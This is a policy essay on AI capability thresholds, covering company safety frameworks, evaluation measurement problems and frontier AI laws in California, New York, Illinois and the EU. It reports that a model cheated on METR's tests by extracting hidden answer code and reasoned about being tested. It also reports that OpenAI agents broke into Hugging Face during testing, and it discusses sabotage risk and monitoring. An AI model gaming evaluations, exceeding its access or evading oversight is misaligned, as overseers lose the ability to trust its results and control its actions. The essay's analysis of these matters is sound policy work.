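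The upper end of the trial's interval, 2.62, applies only to the models that participants used in 2025, so the trial does not prove that AI in late 2026 gives novices little help. The more durable finding is that those models helped beginners in the lab less than their high scores on biology benchmarks suggested. A threshold based on such scores would have been too strict for that risk at the time, but nobody has shown that the gap between scores and practical help has stayed the same.

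### Can anyone measure the capability?

Even a known dose-response curve would be of little use without a reliable way to measure the dose. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human time, of the tasks it completes half the time.

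In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
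| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

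Which figure to use depends partly on what the measurement is for. A stolen answer should count as a failure if the aim is to learn whether a model can do two weeks of programming without cheating. But for judging what the model might do inside someone else's computer network, its ability to find and exploit a weakness is part of the danger.

Scores on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve their earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. The best score with that harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

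OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the games. OpenAI is right that tests rarely measure a model in isolation, though it has an obvious interest in the higher scores.

ARC Prize regards both results as valid for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, since attackers will use whatever set-up works best. But a score of 99.9% is also so close to the maximum that the test could not show whether another model was more capable.

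Test results can also be too high. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that in internal data from OpenAI and Google, models complete much shorter pieces of real research than the time-horizon charts imply. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the update's title that the relevant capabilities are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

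Noise is also easier to measure because it does not react to the sound meter. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, which would make a good test result weaker evidence of how the model will behave after release.

### What rough measurements can still do

Defenders of capability testing can reply that an imprecise measurement can still show that capabilities are rising. With the same harness, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and the newer Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was clearly much better at the games, however one interprets the scores. METR's measurement of Sol failed, but it still concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research.

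Even the ranking of models can depend on how they are tested. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. TNW had published the same comparison itself. Safeguards can also change the order. On GDPx, a test of professional work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and Astra third with 9.6%. Without the three fields where safety filters had interfered, Astra came first, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do therefore has to test it with such filters off.

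Rough measurements are more useful for warning than for enforcing a threshold. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in autumn 2026, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The whole range lies above 1, so METR had good grounds for saying that progress had sped up. But Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and the range is too wide to show whether the company has reached it. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

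This is good enough for an action trigger that leads to more testing or closer monitoring. It is a weak basis for a limit, because a developer that had to stop work could cite the lower end of the range and a critic could cite the upper end.

### How the dose-response relationship fails for AI

For AI, the lack of a safe level is the least important of the four ways a dose-response relationship can fail. A regulator could still set a limit, as with carcinogens, if it knew how steeply the risk rises, but nobody knows that for AI.

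The other three failures all apply, though not equally to every harm. Capability, access and safeguards interact, as force and repetition do in a wrist injury. For misuse, the harm also depends on what attackers decide to do, as it does with violence at work. There are hardly any data on the rarest and worst harms. Cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to learn from them, but attackers and defenders keep adapting, so an estimate from one year may not hold in the next.

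Misaligned behaviour is a different case because it originates in the developer's own product. The developer cannot control a terrorist in the way it can study a model, retrain it and restrict its access. Its position is closer to that of a chlorine plant operator, who can inspect and replace a corroded pipe.

A larger trial with current models would give a better estimate of u for novices, and trials with successive models might produce a dose-response curve. Neither would show how many people want to carry out an attack, or whether a DNA supplier would catch an attacker's order.

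## How have AI companies used capability thresholds?

AI companies have set capability thresholds and promised to act if one of their own models reaches one. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The companies set these thresholds without data showing how much harm to expect at each level of capability.

### The original design

Anthropic called its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, known as AI Safety Levels or ASLs, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* split the procedure into stages:

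1. The company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require.
2. It makes a preliminary assessment of each new model, and a comprehensive one if the model might be close to the threshold.
3. It decides whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. If so, it assesses whether its safeguards meet the required standard.
5. If they do, it may continue. If they don't, it restricts deployment and further scaling.

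Only the fifth step could turn the threshold from an action trigger into a limit.

Anthropic's first policy also included a margin for error. It called for thorough tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The tests were meant to give warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

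This proved hard to carry out. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the resulting risk minimal. According to the log in Anthropic (2026), the company concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

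The 2024 revision extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing could not support one. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to make a case that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. This was stricter in one respect, because the burden of proof now lay with the company, as it does with a British employer. But outsiders could no longer check the result against a test Anthropic had named beforehand.

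Google DeepMind followed with its first framework on 17 May 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A few days later, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

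Companies have been more willing to promise procedures than to say when they would halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found accountability provisions in 12 companies' policies but conditions for halting development in only eight.

### The thresholds at three companies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, High and Critical, for each area of risk it tracks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels".

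| Company | Threshold | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters on dangerous requests, controls on trusted users and protection against theft |
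| OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Stronger safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale (2025 wording) | Reduce the risk to a level the company judges acceptable before release, and protect the model against theft |

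None of these definitions contains a number. A developer must decide what counts as "significantly" or "many", and two careful developers could decide differently about the same model.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced *tracked capability levels* as an earlier warning, as an update to Google DeepMind (2025) explains. These trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but has not yet reached the critical level, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. They resemble the action level in the US noise standard. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

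### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic's policy now has two lists of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. The lists differ most at the highest thresholds. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, identify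 the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals and concern only models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic must then match them. In any other case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

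Two new requirements came in:

- A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for improving safeguards, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed "moderate confidence", and reported success in October 2026 in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).
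- A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, must describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk is left. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy approve it.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must also approve the report. This is a sensible precaution because total risk could keep growing if every developer argued this way.

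In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced a promise about outcomes with duties to set goals, assess hazards, report and review. In workplace law terms, it moved from a conditional limit to something close to a self-imposed process duty.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful research on the most advanced models. The company also found it too rigid to list the controls that future models would need, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about a model's safety.

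Critics replied that a promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by citing decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering questions about biology.

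Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, because a pause does less good if a rival immediately takes the company's place. But by its own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it withdrew the pledge. Amodei's examples suggest that the company is sincere about safety, but a company can be sincere without giving outsiders a way to predict when it would pause.

OpenAI had already allowed itself similar flexibility. Its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the change does not increase overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

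### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI's thresholds had caused a dispute before Astra. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had left them out. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

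Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) revisited the question in July, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents had reportedly operated independently for days, which seemed to meet OpenAI's second condition. OpenAI had therefore been able to define both the threshold and the combination of abilities that would trigger the safeguards.

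In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not yet declared that Astra had reached the level, so it could choose which work to stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it paused a significant number of projects involving Astra or cyber research until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold.

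OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face attack as the two reasons for the added urgency. The pause therefore can't be attributed entirely to the threshold, and nobody can say how much OpenAI would have paused over the rating alone.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The threshold's definition does not state how many systems a model must break into, how well protected they must be or how often it must succeed, so tests alone could not settle the question and OpenAI had to judge when the evidence was strong enough.

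The company began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full capabilities. Crossing OpenAI's highest threshold delayed some work and restricted some features, but did not prevent the model's release.

A good defence of this outcome is that, if the filters work, most customers get a useful model without its most dangerous ability, which is the framework's purpose. However, the threshold does not measure whether the filters are good enough.

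### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Later that month Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones.

CB-1 concerns attackers with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, that wants to create a weapon whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is the same team with only the best AI models of 2023.

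Anthropic cannot measure either ability directly, so it relies on narrower tests and expert opinion. The laboratory trial with novices came close to testing CB-1 but was too small to show how much the 2025 models helped. A direct test of CB-2 would mean asking a skilled team to develop a new biological weapon. In May 2026, four months before the decision, Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 definition to match the threat it had in mind more closely.

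The finding on CB-1 probably changed little in practice, because under the policy Anthropic responds by maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections it had introduced in 2025. Even if Anthropic had found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, it would not have been obliged to withhold the model. It would have had to protect against a wider range of requests and discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met the much stricter standard it recommends for the industry. Reporting that it did not would be embarrassing, which gives outsiders a reason to look closely at how Anthropic reached its decision on CB-2.

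### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold can act as if it had. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI did so in part with Astra. This approach adds a margin of safety, and it is easiest when the safeguards are ready and inconvenience few customers.

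Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research differently. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a good way to deal with the uncertainty, because the extra safety work did not depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold, which nobody could say with confidence.

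Version 3.0 and its revisions redefined the threshold. One way to reach it is with models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, of which automation could plausibly explain a substantial part. If effective compute normally grows by a factor g each year, and progress speeds up by a factor r, a year of progress is worth:

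Growth in one year = g^r

In Anthropic's example, g is 9 because three times as much compute is used three times as efficiently. A doubling (r = 2) would then mean 81-fold growth in one year.

This is one of the few capability thresholds that include a number, but applying it still required judgement. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In the example above, that factor gives growth of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

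Anthropic had also changed the threshold's definition in July, specifying that it would not be met if AI was dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed level. It explained that it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this difficult to put into practice. The change is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to reach, and a company that revises its own thresholds can't easily prove whether it mainly wanted a better definition or a higher threshold.

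On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

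Relying on expectations has an advantage here, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But it makes the decision harder to check. The filing does not identify the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

Once it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour systematically, and record all critical activity in its AI development, using AI to search the records for security threats. It must also have an outside expert review its Risk Reports, but the plan does not include a pause.

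On 30 November, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it also delayed the main training of its next generation of models from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants.

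### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before release. OpenAI's rules were better suited to deciding whether a finished model was safe to release than to containing one still being tested.

In August OpenAI announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It made continuous monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. The company also dissolved the team that had monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight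 Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new practice. A model now moves from research to use by employees and then to use by the public, and it needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI has also added safety cases to this process. It trains frontier models without live access to the internet. It repeatedly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems, and it monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools.

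Most of these controls apply to frontier models in general, whether or not a model has been found to cross a particular threshold. They resemble the duties in Process Safety Management, which apply as long as the dangerous chemical is on site. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This restriction was firmer than the one that followed the original Astra's Critical rating, because the original went on sale.

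### Limits or action triggers?

Companies have used capability thresholds mainly as triggers for action. Astra reached OpenAI's highest cyber level and Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, and both went on sale with safeguards. The Astra projects that had to wait for better security come closest to an exception, because the suspected threshold temporarily limited them.

Defenders of the original design can reasonably reply that such a limit should rarely stop anyone. A developer that knows it may have to pause has a strong reason to finish its safeguards early, and Anthropic says its policy had this effect. The lack of a dramatic halt is therefore weak evidence that the pledges were empty. A valuable model whose safeguards could not be ready in time would have tested Anthropic's pledge, but the company withdrew it before that happened.

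The longer pauses of 2026 also show that companies will sometimes stop without a threshold that requires it. They paused after an incident, or because executives decided that safeguards were falling behind. This is somewhat encouraging, but voluntary pauses depend on who runs the company and how much a delay would cost.

OpenAI has now proposed limits that all developers would share. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set capability level, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Shared limits would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, since a company that paused would not fall behind rivals that ignored the same risk.

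Capability limits would still need a reliable measure. OpenAI suggests starting with *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

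## Do frontier AI laws set limits or require programmes?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. None of the four laws sets a numerical limit on how capable or how risky a model may be. The numbers they contain mostly determine which developers the law covers, how soon a developer must report an incident and how large a penalty it faces. Several proposals from late 2026 would give governments more say over the level of safety, and one would allow California to limit the computing power that companies use to automate AI research.

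### What the laws require

The template for the American laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

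California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it defines capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, protects its models against theft and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report dangers. Most of this resembles the written programme that California requires of ordinary employers, although SB 53 does not mention safety training for staff.

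New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the trade news site The Paypers reports that large developers must register with the state by then. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which copies most of California's law and adds a yearly outside audit, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. Incident reporting in Illinois starts in January 2028 according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, but in January 2027 according to the software distributor Carahsoft.

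The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more models, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American figure and it has no revenue test. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
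| Scope trigger | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | 10^25 operations, which the developer can contest |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on each model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Register, publish a framework, report on each model, report incidents | As in California, plus yearly outside audits | Evaluate models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, report incidents |
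| Who sets the acceptable risk | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the code's rules and the European Commission's supervision |
| Incident reports due | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

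For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum penalty is $1.5 billion in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. California's penalty alone gives a company of that size little reason to comply with SB 53, though it might comply to protect its reputation.

### Who decides how safe is safe enough

The American laws largely use numbers to determine coverage and leave the level of safety to the developer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) acknowledged in its analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. The statute requires a developer to describe the thresholds it uses but does not set any of them.

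SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from human control. This definition establishes which disasters developers have to plan for, but it sets no limit on how probable such a disaster may be. One developer could refuse to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, another could accept a 1 in 100 chance, and both could comply.

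Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, which gives the framework more force than a voluntary policy. But a developer can limit its exposure to penalties by promising little. It can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with the pledge to pause in its own policy, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 therefore requires less of an AI developer than California's general programme rule requires of a warehouse owner. The warehouse owner must correct a hazard within a time that reflects its severity, regardless of the written programme, and an inspector can judge whether that happened. SB 53 gives the state no comparable standard for judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic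 way to check whether developers keep even their own commitments. Illinois's audits partly fix the lack of compliance checks but not the lack of a standard, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. This was a general duty with no numerical limit, like those in workplace law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 was the compromise, and lawmakers narrowed it further before it passed. Among other changes listed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped audits that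 would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue trigger from $100 million to $500 million.

The best argument for this approach is that the state did not know enough in 2025 to set a standard. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws while companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions.

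This is a reasonable purpose, but the law's definition of a reportable incident works against it. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. CalMatters overlooks this category and describes the other three as the only ones. Even with this category, a developer need not report many near misses, from which the state could learn the most. Process Safety Management, by contrast, requires chemical plants to investigate incidents that could have led to a catastrophic release.

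### The EU's risk tiers

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits a few, such as social scoring. Its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models are mainly process duties. Developers must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale risks from these models' most advanced capabilities. The Act does not specify how much of this risk is acceptable.

The code of practice fills part of the gap. A developer that signs it must define *systemic risk tiers* for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what models can do, and the developer's model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, with a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If the risk is not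 acceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

The code thus requires a developer to set a limit, which no American state does. However, the developer still chooses the limit, and two signatories could choose very different ones. The EU differs more from the American states in its enforcement powers. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. A developer with very lax tiers would have to defend them to a regulator with those powers, although it can decline to sign the code and try to show compliance in some other way, as Meta did in 2025.

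### Which developers should the laws cover?

A capability threshold would be a more direct scope trigger than training compute. But a developer would have to train and test a model before it knew whether the law applied, whereas it can calculate training compute in advance. Compute does well on three criteria that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the triggers each year: whether developers can tell beforehand that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

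The compute threshold works less well for identifying dangerous models. SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its threshold reflects one change in training methods. But it does not count the computation a finished model uses to reason before answering, which can greatly improve the results.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Many of these will be well behind the frontier by then. A small company, meanwhile, might find a way to train a dangerous model with less computing and stay below the threshold.

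California's SB 53 spares small companies most of the paperwork by requiring safety frameworks only from developers above a revenue threshold. The threshold also leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue does not need a framework, however large its models are. It must still report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the 2024 veto, favoured a wider set of triggers, including benchmark results and the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. These would track risk more closely, but they would be harder to apply before a model exists and easier to dispute afterwards.

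In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model, using a trigger such as the company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of what makes a developer safe or dangerous is not specific to any single model, including how it guards its secrets, how it uses unreleased systems internally, and whether its staff can raise concerns. A spending trigger would also still work if training methods changed, since frontier companies spend heavily whichever method they use. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues.

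Spending is no better than compute as a measure of danger. One company could spend a billion dollars on harmless products, and another could copy an expensive discovery cheaply. A spending trigger also depends on accounting categories that a company can adjust. But a trigger that sets a law's scope only has to cover roughly the right companies, and there are so few frontier developers that a spending trigger would probably cover nearly all of them.

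In practice the two sides are closer than they sound. The American laws identify a developer by its model, then apply many of their duties to the whole company, including its use of unreleased models. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The budget test means that a laboratory with no revenue could still be covered.

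How easily a government can correct a trigger may matter more than which trigger it starts with. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them. Mondaq reports that a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models, created by President Donald Trump's executive order, has no compute figure and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models. This makes the scheme very flexible, but a developer cannot predict whether its next model will be covered.

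### Federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it outlines a safety programme without creating a process duty.

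Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would create enforceable duties. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill from its sponsors' summary. The bill starts from the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, but would let the Department of Commerce change the figure by rule. As in California, large developers would have to publish a framework and comply with it, but the department would write minimum requirements for those frameworks. It could use that power either to list topics that every framework must cover or to specify how strong the safeguards must be.

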